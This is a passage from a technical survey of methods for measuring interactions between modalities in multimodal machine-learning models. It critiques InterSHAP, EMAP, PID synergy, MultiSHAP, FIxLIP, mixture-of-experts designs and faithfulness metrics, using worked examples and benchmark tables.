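*MultiViz* (2022), a set of tools for visualizing multimodal models, tests for interaction using the mixed second derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1\partial x_2$. For a smooth function, this derivative is zero everywhere exactly when the function is additive. But many networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere regardless of interaction. For example, $\max(0, x_1+x_2-1)$ computes AND for inputs of 0 and 1, but its mixed second derivative is zero except along the line where its two linear pieces meet. Second differences detect the interaction because they compare outputs on both sides of that line.

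### Effects that cancel

Global InterSHAP averages each effect over the dataset before taking absolute values. In the adjustable model, $\lambda x_1x_2$ and $(1-\lambda)x_1$ are each positive as often as negative, so both average to zero and the score is 0/0. In a random sample, the averages differ from zero by chance, so the score is a ratio of chance fluctuations. At $\lambda = 0.5$, half of large samples would give a score below 29% or above 71%.

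Wenderoth and colleagues average before taking absolute values so that masking errors don't inflate the score, and they have some evidence for this choice. On data where one modality contained all the information, they scored the exact function that generated the labels, so the correct score was zero. The global score was 0.0%, but the per-example scores averaged 1.8%. They attribute the difference to masking errors, which average out over the dataset unless you take absolute values first. If the errors around a true value of zero are normally distributed, their average absolute value is about 0.8 standard deviations, however many examples there are.

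However, averaging first removes real interactions as well as the errors. Wenderoth and colleagues use the probability of the most likely class as the output, which avoids 0/0 in the adjustable model. But below $\lambda = 0.5$, the predicted class follows $x_1$, so the first input always raises that class's probability, while the interaction raises it for half of the examples and lowers it for the other half. The interaction's effects cancel in the average, and the global score is 0%. Above 0.5, the roles are reversed and the score is 100%. The score therefore jumps at the same $\lambda$ as EMAP's accuracy loss, even though it was designed to ignore performance.

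This matters for papers that rank models by the global score. *MSCR* (2026), for instance, reports that its training method raises global InterSHAP in three settings. The increase could mean that interactions became larger, or that they favored the predicted class more consistently.

Researchers can avoid both inflation and cancellation by estimating each interaction effect twice, with separate random replacements for the masked inputs, and averaging the products of the two estimates. The independent errors cancel on average, so the result estimates the mean squared effect, in which positive and negative effects can't cancel.

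### Output, masking and comparisons between models

Fumagalli and colleagues end their comparison of explanation methods with four questions for practitioners, which also work as a list of what to report:

- Is the explanation about one output, the variation in outputs or the model's performance?
- Does it concern single inputs, the joint influence of a group or interactions?
- Does masking use a fixed baseline, the marginal distribution or the conditional one?
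- Do effects involving further inputs count not at all, partly or fully?

Even a description that seems precise, such as "the probability of the most likely class", can be read in two ways. The class could be chosen once, with all inputs present, or chosen again for each masking. In the adjustable model at $\lambda = 0.75$, global InterSHAP is 100% under the first reading and 67% under the second, where the average output is 0.875 with both inputs, 0.625 with the first alone, and 0.5 with the second alone or neither.

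The choice of masking method can affect a score more than the differences under study. Masking with zeros instead of the average raised the score of one of Swift and colleagues' tumor models by 9.1 percentage points, while the largest difference between their four architectures was 1.8 points. Swift and colleagues warn against comparing absolute InterSHAP values across studies.

Comparing different kinds of score is riskier still. The survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) states that InterSHAP measures markedly more synergy than PID on a purely synergistic dataset. Wenderoth and colleagues report 99.7% for InterSHAP and 0.39 for PID, and note that the PID value has no standard unit. The InterSHAP value is a share of the model's output and the PID value is an amount of information, so neither can be larger than the other.

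Two kinds of score can agree on the direction of a change but differ on its size. *InfMasking* (2026), which presents a training method meant to encourage synergy, reports InterSHAP and estimated synergy for MAMI, a dataset of memes. Mean InterSHAP rose from 3.81% to 6.73%, a relative increase of 77%, while estimated synergy was 18% higher. There is no reason to expect equal increases, because InterSHAP concerns the model's predictions, while the synergy estimate concerns the true label and the features extracted from each modality.

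### Sampling error

Networks trained on the same data differ because training starts from random values. Wen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning*, trained networks from 15 random seeds with and without an objective meant to encourage synergy:

| Dataset | Test examples | InterSHAP without | InterSHAP with | p-value |
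|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-FUNNY | 1,058 | 5.78% | 7.32% | 0.018 |
| MIMIC | 3,262 | 1.34% | 2.54% | 0.003 |

These averages support an increase, but a single pair of networks would be weak evidence. The test statistic for UR-FUNNY implies that the differences between paired networks had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, more than the average difference of 1.54. If the differences are roughly normal, about one pair in four would show a decrease.

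Wen and colleagues repeated the analysis on two smaller test sets, with 686 and 138 examples, and concluded that the scores were too noisy to compare methods reliably. Many datasets for detecting emotion or sarcasm are about this size.

Swift and colleagues resampled the results from their 115 test patients 1,000 times to get confidence intervals for the differences between architectures. One model scored 1.79 points lower than the simplest network, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 3.12 points. Another scored 0.37 points lower, with an interval that included zero. These intervals don't cover every source of variation. The simplest network scored 4.82% in this comparison but 1.05% in a separate ten-fold cross-validation, and that gap is larger than any difference between the architectures.

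Estimates of synergy have a bias as well as random error. *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) proposes a correction that assumes the spurious fraction is the same for the total information as for the non-synergistic part. The correction worked well in the paper's examples, but the paper doesn't prove that the corrected values are unbiased.

Better algorithms can't remove the error that comes from estimating covariances from a limited number of examples. *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (Sheelo, Golan and Pakman, 2026) gives an exact formula for the optimum that Thin-PID finds by repeated approximation in the Gaussian case. The formula is over 100 times faster for high-dimensional data, but it assumes the true covariances are known, and researchers still have to estimate them.

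### More than two modalities

With three or more modalities, "the interaction between image and text" can refer to several quantities. Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate this with

$$F = x_1+x_2+x_3+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$$

where the inputs are independent and average zero. Suppose all three inputs equal 1. The interaction between the first two is 1 if only the term $x_1x_2$ counts, and 2 if the three-way term counts fully. The Shapley interaction index includes half of the three-way term and gives 1.5.

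As the alarm example showed, InterSHAP can also fall below 100% for a model that depends only on interaction, and it falls further with four inputs than with three. So its scores can't be compared between models with different numbers of modalities.

In Wenderoth and colleagues' synergy datasets, InterSHAP fell from 98.0% with two modalities to 88.8% with three and 64.1% with four. They mention two possible causes. First, the label is positive only if exactly one modality's bit is 1, so once two bits are 1, the label is known without the remaining modalities. Second, the networks learned the tasks with more modalities less well, with F1 falling from 94.4 to 76.4.

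### Agarwal's principles for explainers

Agarwal proposes three principles for explainers of multimodal models. These are broader than requirements for an interaction score, but both raise the question of what a test can establish.

The principle of Granger modality influence requires an explanation to reflect how much the model relies on each modality. Let $\Delta f_m$ be the change in output when a neutral reference replaces modality $m$, and $\Delta E_m$ the resulting change in the explanation for that modality. For some constants $\alpha_m > 0$ and $\beta_m \geq 0$, every input must satisfy

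$$\Delta E_m \geq \alpha_m\Delta f_m - \beta_m$$

Agarwal intends this condition to prevent an explainer from overstating or understating a modality's role, but the inequality sets only a lower limit, so it doesn't prevent overstatement. It also needs constants fixed in advance, because if the output is a probability, $\Delta f_m$ can't exceed 1, so every explainer satisfies the condition with both constants equal to 1.

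Even with well-chosen constants, the condition doesn't measure interaction, because masking $x_2$ changes the output by $\lambda$ in both the adjustable model and the additive model $(1-\lambda)x_1+\lambda x_2$.

Synergistic faithfulness consists of two tests for each modality. Keeping only the parts the explainer highlights should leave the output nearly unchanged, and removing only those parts should change it substantially. An explainer that highlights haze and cough can pass both tests for either pneumonia model, because removing either sign lowers the output. The tests confirm that the model uses the highlighted parts, but not that it combines them. Removing the highlighted parts from both modalities at once would provide the missing term of the second difference.

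Unified stability requires that explanations change little when an input changes without altering its meaning, or when another modality changes slightly. The second condition is hard to meet when interaction is strong. In the model $f = b\,x_1x_2$, the contribution of $x_2$ is $b\,x_1x_2$, and a small increase $\eta$ in $x_1$ changes it by $b\,x_2\eta$. An accurate explanation must therefore become more sensitive to the other modality as $b$ grows. Accurate explanations of the models with the most interaction would fail a fixed limit on sensitivity.

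Agarwal also calls for synthetic tasks in which each modality's true contribution is known. Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) found a need for this kind of testing in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, their review of research published between January 2020 and early 2024. They describe the evaluation of multimodal explanations as largely non-systematic.

### Whether a score should ignore accuracy

Wenderoth and colleagues argue that an interaction matters even if the prediction is wrong, especially to someone debugging a model. They trained a network to identify four types of blood cell from RNA and protein data. The overall InterSHAP score was only 1.9%, and removing interactions with EMAP did not reduce performance. But a developer who used only EMAP would have missed the interaction for B-cell progenitors, which made up 97 of the 7,132 cells. For these cells, the inputs raised the predicted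 probability by 0.52, and interaction accounted for 0.45 of that increase.

They attribute EMAP's zero to the rarity of such cells, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they applied EMAP to macro F1, which weights every class equally. More likely, removing the interactions changed hardly any answers, even though it changed the probabilities.

The main objection to ignoring accuracy is that a high score may reflect useless interactions. The network trained on random data is an extreme case, with an InterSHAP of 57.8%. In the adjustable model, the interaction can even be harmful. At $\lambda = 0.25$, removing it reduces the mean squared error from 0.125 to 0.0625.

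A score meant to describe what a model computes should ignore accuracy, because the interaction between modalities can change while every answer stays the same. A claim that interaction improves a model requires a separate performance test. Wen and colleagues report that their synergy objective raised accuracy on UR-FUNNY from 63.8% to 65.4% and also raised InterSHAP. The gain in accuracy may come from better use of each modality separately. Applying EMAP to the models trained with and without the objective would help check this.

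*MSCR* pairs InterSHAP with a performance measure called conditional recovery, which is based on how often the multimodal model is right when the single-modality predictors are wrong. The two together are more informative than either alone, although an additive model can also get these cases right by adding two weak signals.

### Shares and absolute amounts

The adjustable model isn't a clean test of whether a score rises with interaction, because raising $\lambda$ also weakens the single-modality effect. The model $f = a\,x_1 + b\,x_1x_2$ separates the two. With $a$ and $b$ positive, its per-example InterSHAP is $b/(a+b)$ and the interaction's variance share is $b^2/(a^2+b^2)$. Both rise with $b$ when $a$ is fixed, but both also fall when $a$ grows and the interaction stays the same:

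| $a$ | $b$ | InterSHAP | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 1.2% |

Switching $x_2$ between −1 and +1 changes the output by 2 in every row. Someone who saw only the shares might conclude that the model had almost stopped combining its inputs.

This ambiguity affects Swift and colleagues' main finding, that better tumor models had equal or lower interaction. One architecture predicted survival much better than the simplest network and had a lower InterSHAP (3.03% versus 4.82%). Its interaction may have been smaller, but the same two scores would result if the interaction were equal in both networks and the single-modality terms were about 62% larger in the better one.

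The argument for shares is that absolute amounts depend on the overall size of the output. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 10 makes it more confident and its interaction effects ten times as large, but doesn't change its answers or the effects' shares of the logits. Shares can also be compared across outputs in different units, such as a log-risk and a logit. When a share changes, reporting the average size of the interaction and of each single-modality effect alongside it would show which of them changed.

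### Requirements that conflict

No single number can settle the dispute about shares, because three reasonable demands contradict each other:

- Multiplying the whole output by a constant leaves the score unchanged.
- Changing only the single-modality effects leaves the score unchanged.
- Increasing only the interaction raises the score.

Suppose a score must stay the same when the whole output is rescaled and when only a single-modality effect changes. Doubling the output of $a\,x_1+b\,x_1x_2$ gives $2a\,x_1+2b\,x_1x_2$, and reducing the single-modality effect from $2a$ back to $a$ then gives $a\,x_1+2b\,x_1x_2$. Neither step changes the score, but the final function differs from the original only in having twice the interaction, so its score should be higher. Measuring interaction as a share violates the second requirement, while measuring it as an absolute amount violates the first.

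Information measures face a similar problem, since no decomposition can have non-negative parts, satisfy a chain rule and stay the same under relabeling. Matthias and colleagues show that the contradiction remains even if some parts can be negative, as long as the decomposition must give zero redundancy when one input is uninformative and full redundancy when each input alone determines the target.

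The requirement that a score be zero only for additive models also conflicts with using only realistic inputs. As the example of the matching bits showed, an additive network and an interacting one can give identical outputs on all realistic inputs, so no score calculated from those outputs can tell them apart.

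## Interaction between particular image regions and words

A single interaction score can show that a model combined a photograph with a question, but not which parts it combined. To find the color of the chair next to the blue couch, a model should connect the word "couch" with the part of the image that shows the couch. Another model might connect the word "color" with the brightest object in the room and get the same interaction score. Telling the two models apart requires a separate interaction value for each pair of an image region and a word.

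The second difference can also measure the interaction between an image region and a word. Researchers divide the image into square patches and the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and mask one patch, one token, both or neither. The number of combinations makes this difficult. An image with 49 patches and a text with 10 tokens form 490 pairs, and for each pair the other 57 patches and tokens can be visible or masked in about $10^{17}$ ways, each of which may give a different second difference.

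### DIME and MultiViz

Two early methods avoid these combinations. *DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) splits a model's output into an additive part and an interaction part, as EMAP does, and explains each part with LIME, which hides random pieces of an input and fits a linear model to the changes in the output. In one example, a model answered "glass" when asked what a table was made of. The additive part highlighted a bottle, a wine glass and the glass table, while the interaction part highlighted only the table.

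They also tested DIME on a network trained on pairs of random vectors with ten numbers each. The label depended on the sum of all the numbers plus the dot product of the vectors. Only the dot product is an interaction, so the correct explanation of the interaction part is the products of numbers in the same position. DIME's explanations for the two inputs had correlations of 0.96 and 0.95 with these products, compared with 0.63 and 0.65 for LIME without the split.

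DIME perturbs one modality at a time, so it can show that the table matters to the interaction, but not which word the table interacts with. *MultiViz* uses gradients to connect a word to particular image regions. It differentiates the output with respect to the numbers that represent a word, adds up the results, and differentiates the sum with respect to every pixel. For the word "birds", this highlighted the birds in a photograph.

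The gradients take far less computation than thousands of masked runs, but they require access to the network's internals. Like other mixed second derivatives, they miss interactions in piecewise linear networks, and opposite effects can cancel when the results for a word are summed. In a user study, seeing the interactions as well as the importance of each modality helped people predict a model's answers to questions about photographs. They were right 65% of the time instead of 55%, but only three people saw each version.

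### MultiSHAP

Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, estimate the Shapley interaction index for every pair of a patch and a token. The result is a matrix with a row for each patch and a column for each token. They call positive values synergistic and negative values suppressive. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose a random set of patches and tokens to leave visible. Set the other patches to zero and replace the other tokens with a mask symbol.
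2. For a patch and a token that are both hidden, calculate the second difference from revealing them.
3. Do the same for every other hidden pair.
4. Repeat with new random sets and average the values for each pair.

Wang and Wang used 128 random sets per example, which took 70 seconds on a laptop. A given patch and token are both hidden in about a quarter of the sets, so each value in the matrix is the average of second differences from only about 32 sets.

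The algorithm as printed estimates a Banzhaf interaction index rather than the Shapley index. The Banzhaf index gives equal weight to every set of visible features, whereas the Shapley index gives equal weight to every possible number of them, from none to all. If each of 57 other features is visible with a probability of one half, usually between 21 and 36 are visible, so nearly blank and nearly complete inputs hardly ever occur. Wang and Wang also mention sampling by set size, so their software may differ from the printed algorithm.

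To summarize a matrix, they divide the sum of its positive values by the sum of all its absolute values. This synergy ratio is above 0.5 if positive interactions outweigh negative ones. They describe four patterns:

| Task | Answer | Synergy ratio | Wang and Wang's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose a genetic syndrome from a face | Correct | 0.54 | The question and the telling facial features reinforce each other |
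| Diagnose the same syndrome in another patient | Wrong | 0.46 | The model suppresses evidence from the eyes and mouth |
| "Are both dogs white?" | Correct | 0.41 | The model suppresses misleading evidence from the white dog |
| Name the color of a bottle's top | Wrong | 0.62 | The question interacts with irrelevant colorful objects |

These patterns are the four combinations of a high or low ratio with a right or wrong answer, so finding an example of each is not surprising. The explanations of errors are also unclear, because the sign of an interaction depends on which answer's score is analyzed, and the paper describes this answer both as the model's prediction and as the correct answer. These differ whenever the model is wrong. For example, the model answered that the bottle's top was orange, but the heatmap is labeled "white", the correct answer. If the heatmap shows interactions for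 "white", positive interactions with the colorful objects supported the correct answer and can't explain the error.

The ratio is also a poor measure of how strong a model's interactions are. Multiplying every interaction by ten leaves it unchanged, and it is about 0.5 when interactions are positive as often as negative. The averages for four datasets were between 0.52 and 0.56, close to what random signs would produce.

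For three genetic syndromes, the averages were 0.61, 0.59 and 0.54, and were higher for syndromes with more distinctive facial features. Wang and Wang take this as support for the method, but three values would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. The matrix is more informative than the ratio because it at least identifies particular pairs that someone can check.

### FIxLIP and weighted Banzhaf interactions

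Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, developed FIxLIP for models such as CLIP. These models turn an image and a text into two separate lists of numbers and output how similar the lists are. FIxLIP approximates the similarity $\nu(M)$ for any set $M$ of visible patches and tokens:

$$\nu(M) \approx e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

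Here $e_i$ is the value of a single patch or token and $e_{ij}$ is the interaction between two of them, which may belong to the same modality. FIxLIP fits these values by minimizing the squared error over random sets in which each patch and token is visible with probability $p$. The resulting $e_{ij}$ are called weighted Banzhaf interactions.

In the alarm that needs a camera, a microphone and a log, the camera and the microphone interact only if the log is present, so their interaction rises from 0.5 to 0.7 when $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7. A higher $p$ also keeps the masked inputs closer to those the model normally receives. In Baniecki and colleagues' tests, a $p$ of 0.7 worked better when up to half of the input was removed, and 0.3 worked better when more was removed.

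The main advantage of these weights is speed. FIxLIP masks each patch and token independently, so it can mask images and texts separately and compare every masked image with every masked text. For example, encoding 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked texts takes 2,000 encoder runs but gives a million similarities. It is unknown whether Shapley weights can be separated this way.

Baniecki and colleagues measured a speed-up of more than 20 times for the model runs and about 5 times for the whole calculation. Because the million similarities are not independent, the paper's bound on the sampling variance guarantees only the precision of 500 independent ones, although the actual precision may be much better. The shortcut doesn't work for models that process image and text together, because they need a separate run for every combination.

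Larger inputs still have too many pairs. For example, 196 patches and 30 tokens form 25,425 pairs, so FIxLIP can first select the 72 patches and tokens with the largest individual values, which leaves 2,556 pairs. This selection could drop a patch whose positive and negative interactions cancel.

To test FIxLIP, Baniecki and colleagues combined photographs of four different objects into one image and named the objects in the text. A word should interact positively with its own photograph and negatively with the others. With four named objects, 81% to 86% of the interaction values, weighted by size, had the expected sign for versions of FIxLIP. The figure was only 37% for Shapley values and 28% for two types of heatmap, as expected for methods that give each patch and word only one value, which can't show which word a patch belongs with. The test assumes that CLIP links each word to the right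 photograph, so a faithful explanation of a model that links them wrongly would also score poorly.

FIxLIP can reveal such confusion. In one example, the strongest interaction was between the caption token "doll" and an image patch containing the word "dollar", so a high similarity score for that image and caption would be correct but for the wrong reason.

### Building the components into a model

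Some researchers build a separate module for each type of interaction instead of explaining a finished model. The result is a mixture of experts, in which another network weights each module's output. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* describes the motivation for an early version, which was that a single model reached an F1 of about 89% on a sarcasm task when image and text were redundant, but only 24% when the sarcasm depended on their combination.

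Xin, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *I2MoE*, train four experts for two modalities, named after redundancy, synergy and the two unique parts. During training, they replace one modality at a time with random numbers and penalize each expert for responding in the wrong way:

- The output of a uniqueness expert should change only when its own modality is replaced.
- The output of the redundancy expert should stay the same whichever modality is replaced.
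- The output of the synergy expert should change whichever modality is replaced.

An expert that adds an image term to a text term also changes its output when either modality is replaced, so the last requirement doesn't make an expert synergistic in the sense of an interaction effect. The same objection applies to *IMEX-FND* (2026), a fake news detector that trains its synergy expert with a similar penalty.

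The original I2MoE compresses each modality into one list of numbers, so it can't show which word interacts with which region. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) introduced FL-I2MoE, which keeps patches and tokens separate. The paper estimates the Shapley interaction index for pairs inside the synergy expert and uses a new measure, the redundancy gap, for pairs inside the redundancy expert.

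For features $u$ and $v$, let $g_u$, $g_v$ and $g_{uv}$ be the increases in the expert's output from revealing the first, the second or both, and let $g_{\max}$ be the larger of $g_u$ and $g_v$. Averaging over random sets of other visible features gives

$$R_{\text{red}} = \frac{\text{mean}\big[\max(0,\min(g_{uv},g_{\max}))\big]}{1+\text{mean}\big|g_{uv}-g_{\max}\big|}$$

Despite the name, a high value indicates redundancy. Four simple models that look for haze and a cough show how the formula behaves:

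| Model | Haze alone | Cough alone | Both | $R_{\text{red}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sign is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each sign adds half a point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Both signs are necessary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only haze matters | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows that a pair gets the highest score even if one of its features does nothing, because the formula uses the larger of the two single effects. Kim and colleagues describe redundancy as a case where either feature alone should be nearly enough, but the measure can't distinguish this from uniqueness.

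To test whether the pairs they identify matter, they took the most important 10% of features in each modality, formed all pairs across the modalities, and masked 5% of these pairs. They compared random pairs with the highest-ranked ones. The results are percentages, F1 for the movie genre dataset MM-IMDb and accuracy for the other two:

| Dataset | Expert | Nothing masked | Random pairs | Highest-ranked pairs |
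|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IMDb | Synergy | 67.89 | 57.03 | 56.00 |
| | Redundancy | 67.89 | 61.36 | 59.32 |
| ENRICO (app screens) | Synergy | 54.79 | 51.37 | 47.95 |
| | Redundancy | 54.79 | 52.40 | 51.71 |
| MMHS150K (hate speech) | Synergy | 70.04 | 67.96 | 67.98 |
| | Redundancy | 70.04 | 68.39 | 67.45 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that masking the highest-ranked pairs always does more damage, but their results for synergy on MMHS150K show no such effect. The ENRICO accuracies correspond to a test set of 292 screens, so the difference there is ten screens for synergy and two for redundancy. All the results come from one trained model per dataset.

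Even a large difference would be weak evidence of interaction, because the test masks both features of a pair but never each one separately. Masking two features with strong individual effects would cause a large drop in an additive model too. The highest-ranked pairs may also contain more of the strongest features than the random pairs do, or a different number of distinct features.

### Does a "synergy" expert carry synergy?

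A follow-up by the same group addresses this question more directly. Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, warn that the experts' roles may be nominal. They trained FL-I2MoE on Wenderoth and colleagues' artificial data, where the type of interaction is known, and measured how much weight the matching expert received. They then added a penalty that discourages the experts from representing the inputs in similar ways:

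| Data | Weight of the matching expert | With the added penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to first modality | 30.7% | 41.6% |
| Unique to second modality | 22.2% | 33.0% |
| Redundant | 26.2% | 39.6% |
| Synergistic | 16.1% | 27.0% |

An even split among four experts would give each 25%. On synergistic data, the synergy expert got less than that without the penalty and barely more with it.

A higher weight wouldn't be conclusive either, because the network that sets the weights receives both modalities and can create an interaction by itself. Suppose each modality supplies one bit, one expert always outputs "yes", and another always outputs "no". If the weighting network selects the first expert when the bits differ and the second when they agree, the model computes XOR even though neither expert combines the bits.

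The training penalties for the roles didn't make importance scores more reliable. On ENRICO, Kim and colleagues compared how much a prediction fell when they masked the highlighted features and when they masked random ones. The difference was 16.5 points without either type of penalty, 13.2 with only the role penalties and 29.1 with both types. This supports separating the experts' representations, but it doesn't show which expert computes the interaction.

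No published test has shown that the synergy expert carries synergy. The first FL-I2MoE paper found positive interaction values among the top pairs in the synergy expert, but selecting the highest of many noisy estimates produces positive values anyway. The paper also doesn't compare these values with those of the other experts. A better test would calculate second differences for every expert and for the weighting network, on data with a known interaction.

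### Why deleting image regions can fail

Researchers often evaluate an explainer by deleting the image regions it highlights, starting with the most important. If the explainer is right, the model's confidence should fall quickly. In an insertion test, they start from a blurred or blank image and reveal the same regions, which should make confidence rise quickly.

*Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) shows how redundancy undermines both the deletion and insertion tests. Suppose a model answers "yes" with confidence 1 when given either the image or the question "Is there a tennis racket?" Deleting the racket from the image doesn't lower the model's confidence, so an explainer that correctly highlights the racket gets the worst possible deletion score. In the insertion test, confidence is already 1 before any region is revealed, so every explainer gets a perfect score,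 including one that picks regions at random.

Explainers were ranked once by masking image regions and once by masking words. The two rankings were unrelated, with a Kendall correlation of −0.06, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Redundancy may not be the only cause, since an explainer can be good at identifying important regions and bad at identifying important words.

### Synergistic Faithfulness

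Ky and colleagues' alternative masks the highlighted parts of both modalities and calculates a second difference. Let $I_k$ and $T_k$ be the fractions $k$ of the image and text that an explainer ranks highest, $I_{-k}$ and $T_{-k}$ the image and text without them, and $\emptyset$ a masked modality. The model's confidence is $f$:

$$s_{\text{ins}}(k) = f(I_k,T_k) - f(I_k,\emptyset) - f(\emptyset,T_k) + f(\emptyset,\emptyset)$$

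$$s_{\text{del}}(k) = f(I_{-k},T_{-k}) - f(I_{-k},T) - f(I,T_{-k}) + f(I,T)$$

$$F_{\text{syn}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \big[s_{\text{ins}}(k)+s_{\text{del}}(k)\big]\,dk$$

When a model needs one image region and one word together, an explainer scores close to 1 if it ranks both first and close to 0 if it ranks both last. Every explainer scores 0 on an additive model.

Synergistic Faithfulness avoids a flat deletion curve, but when the evidence is redundant it still scores a correct explanation below a wrong one. Suppose the model outputs 1 if the input contains the racket, the word "racket", or both, and 0 if it contains neither. For an explainer that ranks both first, the second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for insertion and 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1 for deletion, so its score is about −1. An explainer that ranks them last scores about 0.

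Ky and colleagues compared the metric with the exact Shapley interaction index on 200 examples and found a Spearman correlation of 0.92. Calculating the exact index for thousands of patches and tokens is impossible, so they merged the highlighted patches into one unit, the highlighted tokens into another, and everything else into a few groups. The correlation therefore supports the metric as an approximation for these groups, but not for individual patch-word pairs. The metric took 11 seconds per example and the exact index took 281, which they report as a 24-fold speed-up.

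They graded eight explainers and a random baseline on three vision-language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The table gives the average over three benchmarks, followed by the scores for each model on RePOPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture:

| Explainer | All benchmarks | RePOPE, Qwen2.5-VL | RePOPE, LLaVA-1.5 | RePOPE, InternVL-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.102 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.178 |
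| Rollout | 0.101 | 0.058 | 0.036 | 0.177 |
| Grad×Rollout | 0.099 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.147 |
| Input×Gradients | 0.090 | 0.062 | 0.028 | 0.158 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.089 | 0.071 | 0.023 | 0.162 |
| GradCAM | 0.084 | 0.079 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.029 | 0.140 |
| TAM | 0.081 | 0.064 | 0.025 | 0.122 |
| Random | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.022 | 0.126 |

The top three explainers all trace how information passes through a model's attention layers. LLaVA-CAM and TAM, which were designed for vision-language models, barely beat the random baseline. Ky and colleagues suggest that these two mostly highlight conspicuous objects. The order varies across models, and on RePOPE a different explainer comes first for each model. The benchmark leaves out MultiSHAP and FIxLIP, the methods that estimate interactions between particular regions and words, because they would take too long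 to run on these models.

The random baseline scores well above zero because every explainer's curve has the same two endpoints. At $k=0$ nothing has been revealed or deleted, so both second differences are 0. At $k=1$ both equal the second difference for the whole image and the whole text. The explainer's ranking affects only the curve between these points.

Synergistic Faithfulness is therefore a measure of explainers, not of how much a model's modalities interact. On RePOPE, random highlighting scores 0.126 for InternVL-3.5, while the best explainer for LLaVA-1.5 scores 0.036, so the score depends more on the model than on the quality of the explanation. The second difference at $k=1$ would be better for comparing the models because it requires no explainer.

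## Experiments on models with a known use of both modalities

To check whether an interaction score is right, researchers need a model whose use of its inputs they already know. Nobody knows how a network trained on photographs and questions uses the two, so researchers build artificial tasks that a network can solve only by using its inputs in a certain way.

Hessel and Lee did this for EMAP. They generated pairs of random vectors with 100 numbers each and labeled each pair by whether the dot product was positive. They dropped pairs with a dot product close to zero, so every label was clear-cut, and then scrambled the vectors into a "text" of 1,000 numbers and an "image" of 2,000. Reversing the sign of every number in one vector reverses the label, so neither vector alone carries any information about the label.

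| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy under EMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, which is additive | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| Support vector machine | 99.6% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 99.0% | 53.8% |

EMAP left the additive model unchanged and reduced the other two almost to guessing, as it should.

### The XOR datasets

Wenderoth and colleagues used XOR to compare four scores on the same networks. They generated each example as follows:

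1. Draw two random bits. The label is their XOR.
2. Replace each bit with a vector of random numbers that average −0.35 if the bit is 0 and +0.35 if it is 1. The numbers vary so much that a single one says little about the bit, but many together reveal it.
3. Distribute the two vectors over the modalities.
4. Scramble each modality with its own random matrix, giving 110 features for the first and 90 for the second.

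Step 3 determines which kind of information the dataset contains:

| Version | First modality | Second modality |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | Both bits | Noise |
| Synergistic | First bit | Second bit |
| Redundant | Both bits | Both bits |
| Random | Noise | Noise |

In the random version, the label is a coin toss. The unique version is a good control because the network still has to compute XOR, but within one modality. A score for interaction between modalities should be zero there, even though a score that counted every interaction between features would be high.

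Each dataset had 20,000 examples. Wenderoth and colleagues trained small early-fusion networks from three random seeds and obtained these averages:

| Score | Unique | Synergistic | Redundant | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterSHAP, global | 0.2% | 98.0% | 38.6% | 57.8% |
| InterSHAP, average per example | 3.4% | 85.8% | 37.3% | 40.0% |
| PID synergy | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| F1 points lost under EMAP | 0 | 43.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
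| SHAPE, in F1 points | 16.5 | 27.6 | −47.1 | 15.1 |

The correct score is known only for the first two columns, where it is 0% for the unique data and 100% for the synergistic data. Every measure scores the synergistic data higher, but global InterSHAP comes closest to the correct values. For the exact XOR function, which reads the bits without error, global InterSHAP was 0.0% and 99.7%, respectively.

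EMAP can't lower accuracy by much more than 50 points, because guessing already gets about half the answers right. It lowered the accuracy of the exact XOR function by 49.1 points.

SHAPE has an even lower maximum score. Wenderoth and colleagues assumed that a model without any input always predicts the most common class, which gives an F1 of 33.3 when two classes are equally common. A model given one bit of an XOR gets about 50. If SHAPE is the second difference in F1, a perfect XOR model should score 100 − 50 − 50 + 33.3 = 33.3, and the reported value is 33.1. SHAPE also gave 16.5 to the network trained on unique data, which hardly combines the modalities. Wenderoth and colleagues attribute this to the masking and the choice of baseline.

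The PID values are the hardest to defend. Synergy was higher for random data than for XOR. The exact XOR function scored only 0.39, although XOR of two fair bits has 1 bit of synergy. Wenderoth and colleagues used the CVX estimator, and clustering the noisy features for it probably destroyed much of the information.

### When a network fails to learn XOR

Wenderoth and colleagues also trained networks with other fusion designs on the synergistic data:

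| Fusion | F1 | InterSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 92.4 | 98.0% |
| Intermediate | 80.0 | 94.8% |
| Late | 49.7 | 0.5% |

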